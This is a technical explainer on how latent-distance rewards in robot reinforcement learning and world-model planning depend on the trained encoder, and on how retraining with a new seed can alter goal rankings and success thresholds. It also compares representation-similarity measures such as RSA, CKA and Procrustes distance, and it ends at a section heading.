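# How Latent-Distance Rewards Change When the Encoder Is Retrained

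## What a latent-distance reward is and what the designer leaves to training

With a latent-distance reward, the designer sets a learning agent's goal by supplying an image of the desired result, such as a cup standing on a mark. A neural network called the encoder turns that image and the agent's current camera view into two lists of numbers, and the agent gets more reward the closer the two lists are to each other. Training the encoder depends partly on chance, so retraining it the same way can change these distances and make the goal somewhat different.

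Latent-distance rewards are usually used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each step. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes. Learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives i steps from now by γ^i, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". The designer's other intentions affect the policy only if the reward reflects them.

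In a simulator, the designer can read the position of every object and write the reward as a formula over positions, but a robot with a camera has only images. Comparing the current image with a goal image pixel by pixel works badly as a reward, because two nearly identical arrangements of objects can differ in many pixels. Large objects also dominate the comparison, and the robot's own arm fills much more of the image than the puck it should push.

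### The reward and where it came from

An encoder is a trained network that maps an observation to a vector of numbers. That vector is the observation's latent, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. With e for the encoder, s for the current observation and g for the goal image, the latent-distance reward is

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length. The reward is zero when the two latents coincide and becomes more negative as they move apart.

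An early and influential version is RIG, short for reinforcement learning with imagined goals, which Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built for robot arms. They first let a random policy move the arm and stored what the camera saw: 100 images for a reaching task, 10,000 for the others. On these images they trained a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a latent and one that reconstructs the image from it, with a penalty that pulls the latents toward a standard bell-shaped distribution. The agent then practised. It drew a random latent, treated it as a goal, acted, and collected the reward above. At test time a person supplied a real goal image and the encoder turned it into the goal latent. (Plain Euclidean length had worked better than a weighted variant, the Mahalanobis distance.)

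RIG was trained without object positions, and it still worked on a physical arm. In 15 test runs of a pushing task, it left the puck 4.5 cm from its target on average, against 14.9 cm for a baseline that measured distance in pixels. A second baseline used the same kind of reward with an ordinary autoencoder, without the penalty on the latents, and Nair and colleagues report that such distances often led to no meaningful behaviour. That baseline also drew its practice goals differently, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder. It was still an early hint that the reward depends on the encoder as well as the distance formula.

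Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) provided better evidence in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They trained an encoder on videos of people doing everyday tasks, froze it, and rewarded a robot at each step according to how much that step reduced the latent distance to a goal image. They then tried other well-known pretrained encoders in the same formula. With their encoder, a planner that searched for high-reward actions solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 45% with a larger search budget. With the other encoders, the larger budget made results worse. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking, meaning that the search found ways to score well without doing the task.

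*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) still uses the recipe. Its encoder works on a graph of the objects in the scene instead of raw pixels, and its goal is the average latent of the final frames of several demonstrations, but the reward is again minus the distance to the goal.

A second form replaces the graded reward with a binary one. The agent receives 1 if ‖e(s) − e(g)‖ < ε and 0 otherwise, where the success threshold ε is the latent distance below which the goal counts as reached. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) lists both forms. Practitioners know that the agent can receive 1 without reaching the goal. In *Wish you were here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) point out that when a robot has to plug in a cable, a configuration within ε of the target may still be a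 failed insertion. Protopapa and colleagues found the distance ambiguous near the end of a task for the same reason, and added a separately trained classifier to recognize completion.

### The same distance inside a planner

Many current systems use the distance without training a policy. They learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of an agent's actions, and search for actions whose predicted result is near the goal.

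LeWorldModel, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, is a compact example. It has an encoder and a predictor, which takes the current latent and an action and outputs the next latent. To plan, the system encodes the current image, applies the predictor step by step along a candidate sequence of actions up to a horizon H, and charges the sequence a terminal cost,

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

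where ẑ_H is the predicted final latent and z_g the latent of the goal image. This is the latent-distance reward of the predicted final state, squared and with the sign turned round.

The search uses the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences at random, computes the cost of each, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, Maes and colleagues repeat this up to 30 times, carry out the resulting plan of 25 environment steps, and plan again. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cost and the same kind of search. The main difference is its encoder, DINOv2, a large vision network that others trained on internet-scale image data and that stays frozen throughout.

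*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) observes that in such systems the distance is the only signal that guides the planner toward the goal. The search uses it only to pick the 30 candidates with the smallest distances out of 300, so only the order of the distances matters. Doubling or squaring every distance would leave the plan unchanged. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such changes because it maximizes a sum of rewards over many steps, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order.

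### Who chooses what

Turning a goal image into a reward requires several decisions, which differ greatly in status. LeWorldModel is a good example because Maes and colleagues report their settings and give reasons for most of them.

| Choice | Setting in LeWorldModel | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image | A later frame from the same recorded trajectory as the start | It is the task |
| Training data | Images and actions without rewards, e.g. 20,000 expert episodes for Push-T | Coverage of what can happen in the environment |
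| Training objective | Error in predicting the next latent, plus a penalty against collapse | Latents that help to predict the future |
| Latent dimension | 192 | Success rate drops below about 184 and levels off above it |
| Architecture | Small vision transformer | A different network, ResNet-18, did about as well (94% success against 96%) |
| Normalization | Batch normalization in a layer after the transformer | The transformer's own final normalization obstructed the penalty |
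| Regularization weight | 0.1 | Success rate stays above 80% from 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Training seed | Any | None |

(Collapse is the failure in which the encoder maps every image to nearly the same latent, which makes prediction trivially easy and the latents useless. The regularization weight sets how strongly the penalty against it counts.)

The designer chooses the goal image, the data and the objective for reasons related to what the agent should achieve or learn. Dimension, architecture, normalization and regularization weight are engineering settings. People pick them to get stable training and high success rates, or because the last paper used them. In RIG's hyperparameter table, for example, the penalty weight is 5 because values between 1 and 10 all did well, and the remark beside the reward scaling factor is "Did not tune".

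The remaining factor is the training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. The same is true of a frozen encoder like DINOv2, because its weights also came from a training run with a seed. Everyone who uses the released weights is using the result of that same run.

Even the designer's deliberate choices determine the latent distances only loosely. The designer usually trains the latents to predict or reconstruct well, and the distances are a by-product. You and colleagues note, for example, that LeWorldModel trains on next-latent prediction and the penalty alone, with no supervision of how far apart any two states should be. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, designed their objective so that latent distance would track the time remaining until the goal.

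Developers check whether retraining matters by comparing success rates. Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with three seeds and found 96.0% success on Push-T, with a spread of 2.8 points. This suggests that the recipe as a whole is reliable, but it is weak evidence about the distances. The test used 50 start and goal pairs with the goal at most 25 steps away, so two encoders could both pass it while ordering more distant states quite differently. DINO-WM reached 92.0% on the same test with a spread of 1.6 points, but its encoder is frozen, so new seeds could only have changed the predictor. Whether retraining changes the distances matters in practice because LeWorldModel is easy to retrain, taking a few hours on a single graphics card.

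### One image, and a notion of similarity

Colas and colleagues define a goal in reinforcement learning as a compact representation of the goal paired with a function that measures progress toward it and defines what it means to achieve it. In a latent-distance reward, the representation is e(g) and the function is the distance to e(g), so both depend on the encoder. The designer directly specifies only one image, g. An image of a cup on a mark also shows the lighting, the table and the position of the robot's arm, and nothing in it indicates that the cup being upright matters more than the arm being on the left, so what counts as similar to the image depends on the encoder.

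*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares three standard mechanisms for preventing collapse and finds that the encoder mixes tipped and upright cups in the latent space under all three. Planning toward a goal forty steps away then fails in 38 to 52% of trials on the cup task, mostly because the agent makes mistakes it cannot undo. The paper's explanation is that preventing collapse "does not give the distances a meaning".

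Even an encoder that keeps the relevant information can produce misleading latent distances. In the TwoRoom task, a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway, and the image depends only on the dot's position. You et al. took a trained LeWorldModel and, for one goal, compared the latent distance from every position with the length of the shortest path. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the two rankings of positions agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical order, 0 no relation). Over the whole map, the correlation was −0.17. Methods that look only at near neighbours could reconstruct the floor plan from the latents, so the latents still contained the dot's position. The planner's success rate fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

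These are results about particular encoders measured against the truth. Retraining raises a different issue, which a toy example makes concrete. Suppose the goal image shows an upright cup on its mark. In state A the cup is upright but 3 cm off the mark; in state B it lies tipped over exactly on the mark. Two encoders from the same recipe both register position and tilt, but with different weights:

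| | Distance from A to the goal | Distance from B to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder | 3 | 2 |
| Second encoder | 3 | 4 |

The tipped cup is nearer to the goal under the first encoder, but the displaced cup is nearer under the second. A reward's goal ranking is the order in which it places a fixed set of states by closeness to one goal, and here the two encoders give opposite rankings. This raises the question of whether retraining a real encoder changes the goal ranking, and by how much.

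Retraining can also change which states count as success. With a success threshold of 2.5, the tipped cup counts as success under the first encoder, but neither state does under the second. The set of successful states can change even when the ranking stays the same. If the second encoder had only doubled the first encoder's distances, the ranking would have been unchanged, but the tipped cup would have moved from distance 2 to distance 4 and no longer counted as success.

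Changing the encoder does not necessarily change the agent's behavior. Every encoder puts the goal image at distance zero from itself, so an agent that can restore the scene exactly may end up in the same place whichever encoder computes its reward. But if A and B are the best outcomes it can reach, the first encoder leads it to knock the cup over, and the second leads it to leave the cup standing 3 cm from the mark.

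## Why two training runs can produce different distances

Retraining the encoder gives every observation a new latent. Whether the reward changes depends on how the new arrangement of latents relates to the old one. Suppose the goal's latent is (0, 0), state A's is (1, 0), and state B's is (0, 1.2), and a state counts as success if its latent is within 1.1 of the goal's. A is at distance 1 and B is at distance 1.2, so only A counts as success.

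| Change to the latents | Distance of A | Distance of B | Nearer state | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2 | A | A |
| Rotation by any angle | 1 | 1.2 | A | A |
| All coordinates doubled | 2 | 2.4 | A | Neither |
| First axis stretched by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | B | Neither |

Rotating, mirroring or shifting the whole latent space doesn't change the distances. Doubling its scale, as in the cup example, keeps the ranking of states but changes which ones count as success. Stretching the first axis reverses the ranking.

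Each change in the table multiplies every latent by a matrix M. If v is the difference between a state's latent and the goal's, the squared distance changes from vᵀv to vᵀMᵀMv. M preserves all distances if and only if MᵀM is the identity matrix, which is true only of rotations and reflections. It preserves the ranking of states by distance, for every possible goal, if and only if MᵀM is a multiple of the identity, which also allows uniform scaling. Two training runs can also differ by a nonlinear map, which stretches some parts of the latent space more than others.

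### What a training objective leaves open

Training adjusts the encoder to lower the value of the training objective. When two encoders reach the same value, the random seed may determine which one a run produces.

A plain autoencoder can scale, stretch or rotate its latents without changing the reconstruction, because the decoder can undo each change. For example, if the encoder doubles every latent, the decoder can halve them before drawing the image.

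RIG and LeWorldModel penalise latents whose distribution departs from a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which removes some of this freedom. Doubling the latents would multiply their variance by four, and stretching one axis by 1.5 would multiply the variance along it by 2.25. Both changes raise the penalty. Rotating the latents does not, because a standard Gaussian has the same shape in every direction.

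Bending can also leave the penalty unchanged. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives the example of a spiral that turns each point about the origin by 180° times its distance from the origin. Points at the same radius turn by the same angle, so the Gaussian distribution does not change. But state A turns by 180° and state B by 216°. If both turn counterclockwise and A is the goal, B's distance from the goal grows from 1.56 to 1.96.

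### Why fitting the images is not enough

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, extend the argument from this freedom to deep generative models in general, which include RIG's variational autoencoder. Such a model draws a latent z at random, and a decoder f maps it to an observation, with some noise. Training fits the model's distribution of observations to the data. If two trained models produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish between them. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all models that produce the same distribution.

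To get from model a's latents to model b's, one decodes with a and then runs b's decoder backwards:

A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

Latent distances are identifiable only if they stay the same under every map between latent spaces that fit the data equally well. In probabilistic principal component analysis, which has a linear decoder and Gaussian latents, the map can only be a rotation, so distances do not change. With a flexible network as decoder, it can in general be any smooth map with a smooth inverse, so straight-line distances can change in almost any way.

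World maps are a useful comparison. The equally good decoders all trace out the same curved surface in the space of images, and each training run lays flat coordinates over that surface, much as a cartographer lays a flat map over the globe. Every flat map of the globe distorts some distances, and different projections distort different ones. Syrota and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for latent spaces: straight-line latent distances can be identifiable only if the surface has no curvature. The length of the shortest path along the surface, the geodesic distance, is identifiable, just as the distance from Paris to Tokyo is the same whichever map one owns. (Across 30 retrained models, it also varied less than the straight-line distance.)

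The proof assumes that the latents lie in a bounded region and that the decoder is smooth, does not flatten any direction, and never maps two latents to the same observation. Ordinary variational autoencoders can violate the last assumption. The geodesic distance is also not an easy replacement for the reward, because each distance requires its own optimization, the result depends on how one measures small differences between images, and a system like LeWorldModel has no decoder to compute it with.

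A larger limitation is that the argument shows only which solutions the training objective allows, and training may produce far fewer of them. The optimizer and the architecture also favour some solutions over others, and could in principle lead every seed to nearly the same distances.

### When the initial weights decide

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out a case in which the optimizer does this, but only from some starting points. Their network has two linear layers. The first turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, which serves as the latent, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but multiplies every latent by Q, which can rotate, scale or stretch the latent space.

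A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows why the initial weights matter. Suppose it must learn to multiply its input by 4. Weights of 2 and 2 work, as do 8 and 0.5, but the second pair puts the latents four times as far apart. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. If both weights start near zero, this difference is near zero, so the weights end up nearly equal in size. If they start large and unequal, the difference persists, and the distances between latents after training still depend on the random initial weights.

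The same holds for the full network. From small initial weights, Q ends up close to a rotation. Two such networks share a similarity matrix, the table of inner products hᵢ·hⱼ between the latents of all pairs of inputs. They therefore share all distances, because ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = hᵢ·hᵢ + hⱼ·hⱼ − 2hᵢ·hⱼ. Saxe and colleagues also prove that the solutions where Q is a rotation have the smallest total squared weights. From large initial weights, Q can be any invertible matrix, and the similarity matrices need not match.

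They illustrated this with four networks that learned seven features of four items through 32 hidden units. Two networks started from weights with a scale of 0.0002. Their individual hidden units responded quite differently, but their similarity matrices were nearly identical. The other two started from a scale of 1 and learned the same mapping from items to features, but their similarity matrices were visibly different.

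Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, later described the full set of solutions for such networks without assuming anything about the data or the learning algorithm. The set is so large that they could pick a perfect solution in which the items' latents form the outline of an elephant. Requiring the smallest weights leaves only one possible similarity matrix. Requiring the smallest latents and output weights also leaves only one, but it is generally a different matrix, so two reasonable ways of keeping a network simple can produce different distances even though each allows only one set of them.

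They also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces a network toward the solutions with a fixed similarity matrix, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on new data does not. This is another reason not to infer much about distances from a good test score.

These exact results are for two-layer linear networks, although Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear ones. A real encoder is deeper, and its objective often acts on the latents directly. The seed's influence may still depend on another setting, as it does here on the scale of the initial weights, which people normally choose to make training stable.

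### A recipe whose best solution fixes the distances

Klindt and colleagues prove that for one recipe, in one kind of world, the freedom disappears apart from rotations and reflections. The recipe is LeJEPA, which LeWorldModel extends to agents that act. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns by predicting latents instead of pixels.)

In their setting, the true state of the world is a list z of N numbers, such as positions and angles. A camera turns z into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent, which depends on z through some function h(z). Training uses pairs of related images, for example two frames of a video, with true states z and z′. The assumptions about the world are:

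- Independence: the coordinates of z are independent of one another, and so are their changes.
- Stationarity: z and z′ have the same distribution.
- Additive noise: each coordinate of z′ is a function of the same coordinate of z, plus noise that does not depend on z.

For their main result they narrow this to a Gaussian world, in which z has a standard Gaussian distribution and

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

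with fresh Gaussian noise η. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two frames, and it has to be the same for every coordinate. The images must also contain enough information to recover z, and the latent must have N dimensions. LeJEPA then minimizes the alignment loss L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², where E denotes the average over pairs, while holding the latents to a standard Gaussian distribution.

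Theorem 1 gives the best possible result: L(h) is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this value exactly when h(z) = Qz for a rotation or reflection Q. The proof splits each latent coordinate into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose shares of the variance w₁, w₂, w₃, … add up to 1. Between two frames, the part of degree d keeps a correlation of only ρᵈ. The coordinate as a whole has correlation

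w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

which is largest when everything is in the linear part. With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate keeps a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one 0.81. The spiral, which the Gaussian penalty could not exclude, therefore loses on alignment.

If one seed reaches the optimum Q₁z and another reaches Q₂z, the distance from a state to the goal is ‖z_s − z_g‖ under both. The two rewards agree on every distance, every goal ranking and every success threshold. (*DSReg* (2026) aims at a stricter kind of recovery, in which each latent coordinate matches one true coordinate up to order and sign. For distances this is no improvement, because a rotation already preserves them.)

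Theorem 4 extends the agreement to planning. If h(z) = Qz and the cost does not change when all states rotate together, then planning with the latents gives the same best actions, at the same cost, as planning with the true states. Squared distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal's latent comes from the same encoder. The theorem assumes that the planner predicts the effects of actions correctly, but Klindt and colleagues do not prove that a planner will learn to do so.

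Theorem 2 is a converse that applies to any world meeting the three assumptions. If the latent coordinates are required only to have unit variance and be uncorrelated with each other, and every best encoder is linear in z, then z must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a coordinate always increases but is not linear, so the encoder stretches some parts of the axis more than others.

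This result concerns agreement with the true state rather than agreement between seeds. Klindt and colleagues note, without a full proof, that when all coordinates share one non-Gaussian distribution and the same dynamics, the best encoders pass each coordinate through the same curve and then differ only by a rotation. Every seed would then compute the same distances, but these would differ from the distances between true states.

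### How far apart two imperfect seeds can be

Actual training stops short of the exact optimum, and Theorem 3 covers this case for the Gaussian world. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the lowest value possible for latents with the same total variance. Let ε be the distance between the latents' covariance matrix and the identity matrix (the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries), and let D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). If the latents average to zero, there is a rotation or reflection Q with

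E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

The term D limits how much of the latents can be nonlinear in z. The other term limits how far the linear part can be from a rotation.

Klindt and colleagues state this for a single encoder. The bound for two seeds that follows is a derivation from Theorem 3 and does not appear in their paper. Let h₁ and h₂ be encoders from two seeds, with rotations Q₁ and Q₂. The rotation R = Q₁Q₂ᵀ lines up the second encoder's latents with the first's. Because R preserves lengths, Rh₂(z) is as close to Q₁z as h₂(z) is to Q₂z. The triangle inequality then gives

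√E‖h₁(z) − Rh₂(z)‖² ≤ 2√(D + (ε + D)²)

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05 in 8 dimensions, the lowest possible loss is about 1.6, so both encoders are within roughly 1% of it. Then D = 0.018/0.18 = 0.1, and each encoder's error bound is 0.1 + 0.15² = 0.1225. The square root is 0.35, so the aligned latents of the two seeds differ by at most 0.70 root-mean-square. Two randomly drawn states are typically √(2 × 8) = 4 apart, so this bound is less than a fifth of a typical distance.

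A reward depends on two latents, the state's and the goal's, and both can have errors. For a state and a goal drawn independently, the squared errors add, so the distances under the two seeds can differ by up to √2 × 0.70 ≈ 0.99 root-mean-square. Distances between random states in this world have a standard deviation of about 0.98. The permitted disagreement is about as large as the variation that the goal ranking depends on, so near-optimal training by this standard does not guarantee a stable ranking. The bound is also an average, so the error for a particular goal could be larger.

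This is a worst case, though, and training can do much better. Klindt and colleagues trained five seeds per dimension in simulated Gaussian worlds with 2 to 2,048 dimensions. In every run, a linear function of the latents recovered more than 99.9% of the variance in the true states. The fitted linear maps were close to rotations, with a normalized error that grew from about 0.00001 to 0.02. The encoder's architecture in these runs mirrored the process that scrambled the states, which removes a difficulty that would return with camera images.

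### What real environments break

In the same paper, Klindt and colleagues tested a simulated two-joint arm seen through rendered images. When they drew joint angles from the Gaussian world, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the latents. With angles from 10,000 episodes of a trained policy, using the same arm and renderer, it explained at most 50%. A policy that pursues goals visits some positions far more than others. The wrist spent most of its time near two configurations, and the shoulder often turned past a half circle, where angles wrap around. The score also depended on the seed in some settings. Its standard deviation over three seeds was 0.3 with frames four steps apart and 0.02 with frames eight steps apart.

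This matters for the systems in use because LeWorldModel learned Push-T from expert episodes. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk, so the designer's choice of data would partly determine how much the learned distances depend on the random seed.

The two joints also changed at different rates, and the theory requires a single ρ. Small differences are harmless, but the fastest coordinate must change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Suppose a cup's position has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and the arm's position 0.95. The square of the cup's position then has a correlation of about 0.98, so an encoder with room for two coordinates does better by recording the cup's position and its square than by recording the positions of the cup and the arm. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in simulation. Training runs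 with different seeds might well all make the same substitution, and they would then agree on a distance that ignores the arm.

Objects' positions are not independent when the objects touch. For example, when an arm pushes a block, the two move together, so their positions are correlated. Klindt and colleagues leave dependent coordinates as an open question.

Angles cause a further problem because 359° and 1° are neighbours but lie at opposite ends of a straight axis from 0° to 360°. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theory to such curved state spaces. If the states are spread evenly over a sphere and training holds the latents to the same even spread, the best encoders again differ only by rotations and reflections. If training imposes a distribution of the wrong shape, such as a Gaussian on the angles of a two-joint arm, the encoder has to distort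 the state space to fit. This may affect LeWorldModel on Push-T, because the model's penalty is Gaussian and the block's pose includes an angle.

LeWorldModel also has a learned predictor between the two latents that it compares, which LeJEPA lacks. A flexible predictor could compensate for a bent latent space, so that bending would no longer raise the loss. In an 8-dimensional test, Klindt and colleagues found no sign of this: linear recovery was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a nonlinear one. They have no proof that it holds in general. (They also tested encoders whose latent dimension differs from N, as LeWorldModel's 192 surely does.)

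Finally, the theorems describe the best solution given unlimited data, and training may not find it. In 4,096 dimensions, recovery fell to 0.66 when each training step used 256 examples, and returned to 0.999 with 1,024.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that if different actions change the dynamics in sufficiently varied ways, a related objective recovers each true coordinate separately, without assuming that the states are Gaussian. However, the recovered coordinates can be in any order, and each can differ from the true one by an arbitrary invertible function. An encoder can therefore multiply the first coordinate by 1.5, which reverses the ranking of states A and B, and still satisfy the theorem.

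## Measuring how far two encoders' latents differ

A representation-similarity measure takes the latents that two encoders produce for the same observations and returns a single score for how alike they are. Comparing the latents number by number does not work, because rotating the latent space changes the numbers but not the distances between latents, and the two encoders may produce latents of different dimensions. The similarity measure avoids both problems.

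Every measure of how far two encoders' latents differ gives the same score after certain transformations of one encoder's latents. Rotations, reflections and shifts should leave the score unchanged, since they also leave a distance reward unchanged. Uniform scaling should leave it unchanged too if the measure is used to compare goal rankings, but not if it is used to compare success thresholds.

The example below adds two distant states, C and D, to the earlier example with states A and B. G is the goal, and the second encoder again stretches the first axis by a factor of 1.5.

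| | G | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.2) | (5, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Second encoder | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.2) | (7.5, 0) | (9, 3) |

State A is nearest to the goal under the first encoder, and state B is nearest under the second. In the formulas, X is the table of the first encoder's latents, with one row per observation, and Y is the corresponding table for the second encoder.

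### Correlation of dissimilarity matrices

The most direct measure starts from the distances themselves. For each encoder, one computes the dissimilarity matrix, the table of latent distances between all pairs of observations. Here the first encoder's distances are above the diagonal and the second encoder's below it:

| | G | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | – | 1.00 | 1.20 | 5.00 | 6.71 |
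| A | 1.50 | – | 1.56 | 4.00 | 5.83 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.92 | – | 5.14 | 6.26 |
| C | 7.50 | 6.00 | 7.60 | – | 3.16 |
| D | 9.49 | 8.08 | 9.18 | 3.35 | – |

The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances, matched pair by pair. Neuroscientists introduced the method in 2008 as representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare measurements that had no common units. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. If there are m pairs, and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then

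RSA = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Of the ten pairs in the example, only G–A and G–B swap ranks, each moving by one. RSA is therefore 1 − 12/990 = 0.988.

With Euclidean distances, RSA is unaffected by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that the rank correlation is also unaffected by applying any increasing function to the distances, such as squaring. This suits a planner like LeWorldModel's, which uses only the order of the distances. If there are no ties, a score of exactly 1 guarantees the same goal ranking for every goal in the set. But the score can fall below 1 even when every goal ranking stays the same, because RSA also depends on comparisons that no goal ranking uses, such as whether G–A is shorter than C–D.

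RSA does not specify which distance to use. The original version used the correlation between two latents, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). Euclidean distance matches the rewards discussed here.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. In its common linear form, it uses inner products instead of distances. One first subtracts the mean latent from each encoder's latents, then computes the tables of inner products between all pairs of observations, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables, with each table treated as one long vector:

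CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

In the example, the three sums are 2,731.7, 1,275.5 and 5,910.1, which gives a CKA of 0.995.

CKA ignores shifts because it subtracts the mean, rotations and reflections because they leave inner products unchanged, and scale because the denominator removes it. These are the linear changes that preserve goal rankings. If CKA is exactly 1, the two tables are proportional, and so are all the distances. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes a centred version of RSA as equivalent to CKA.

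A CKA score just below 1 is harder to interpret, because the largest inner products dominate the sums. Kornblith and colleagues see this as an advantage, since Euclidean distances depend mainly on the directions in which the latents vary most, and they found that these directions are similar in networks with different initial weights. But states close to the goal may differ from it only in directions with little variance, which barely affect CKA.

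### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance comes from rotating one encoder's latents onto the other's and adding up the squared gaps that remain:

P² = min ‖XQ − Y‖²

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The minimum has a closed form, ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*, where ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In the example, with the means subtracted, this is 40.1 + 81.6 − 2 × 56.85 = 8.0.

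In this form, the measure changes with scaling but not with rotations, reflections or shifts, and the same is true of a reward with a fixed success threshold. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) also divides each table by its overall size. P² then lies between 0 and 2 and is unaffected by uniform scaling too, like the goal ranking. In the example, P² is 0.013.

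Unlike RSA and CKA, the unnormalized version gives a direct bound on the change in distance. If the best rotation leaves a gap of a between the two encoders' latents for a state and a gap of b for the goal, the distance from state to goal changes by at most a + b. The earlier bound for two LeJEPA seeds limited the root-mean-square size of such gaps.

### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The last of the four measures compares neighbourhoods. For each observation i, let N(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours under the first encoder and N′(i) the same set under the second. The overlap for that observation is

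|N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

and the score is the average over all observations. A common variant, the Jaccard similarity, divides by the size of the union of the two sets instead of k.

In the example with k = 1, the goal's nearest neighbour changes and the other four observations keep theirs, so the overlap is 0.8. With k = 2, the overlap is 1, because A and B are the goal's two nearest neighbours under both encoders, though their order changes.

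With Euclidean distance, neighbour overlap is unaffected by any change to the latents that preserves goal rankings. It is also unaffected by reordering within the k nearest states or within the remaining ones, although such reordering does affect the reward. Klabunde and colleagues note that most work uses cosine similarity to find the neighbours. Cosine similarity is a poor match for a distance reward because it does not depend on the latents' lengths, which affect distances, and it can change when every latent is shifted by the same vector, which leaves distances unchanged.

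### Why canonical correlation is unsuitable

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each encoder's coordinates so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the observations. It then finds more pairs of sums that do not correlate with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations between the two sums in each pair.

The weights can compensate for any invertible linear map, so CCA ignores all such maps. In the example, the second encoder's first coordinate is always 1.5 times the first encoder's, and their second coordinates are equal. Every canonical correlation is therefore 1, and would still be 1 if the factor were 150. By this measure the encoders are identical, even though the state nearest to the goal differs between them.

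The argument for ignoring these maps, as Kornblith and colleagues describe it, is that the next layer of a network can undo any of them, so they do not change what the network computes. A distance reward applies a fixed formula to the latents, with no next layer to undo the map. CCA would therefore miss the differences in distance that arise from large initial weights in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks.

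This problem is worse for wide latents. If the latents are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as observations, an invertible linear map can turn any such set of latents into any other. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by these maps must then give two unrelated encoders the same score as two identical ones. LeWorldModel's latents have 192 dimensions, so this could happen on any set of up to 192 images.

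| Measure | Score in the example | Meaning of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | 0.988 | Same goal ranking for every goal in the set |
| CKA | 0.995 | All distances proportional |
| Procrustes, centred and normalized | 0.013 (0 is perfect) | All distances proportional |
| Procrustes, centred only | 8.0 (0 is perfect) | All distances equal |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.8 for k = 1; 1 for k = 2 | Same k nearest states, in any order |
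| CCA | 1 | Latents related by a linear map; distances may differ |

### How the measures behave on trained networks

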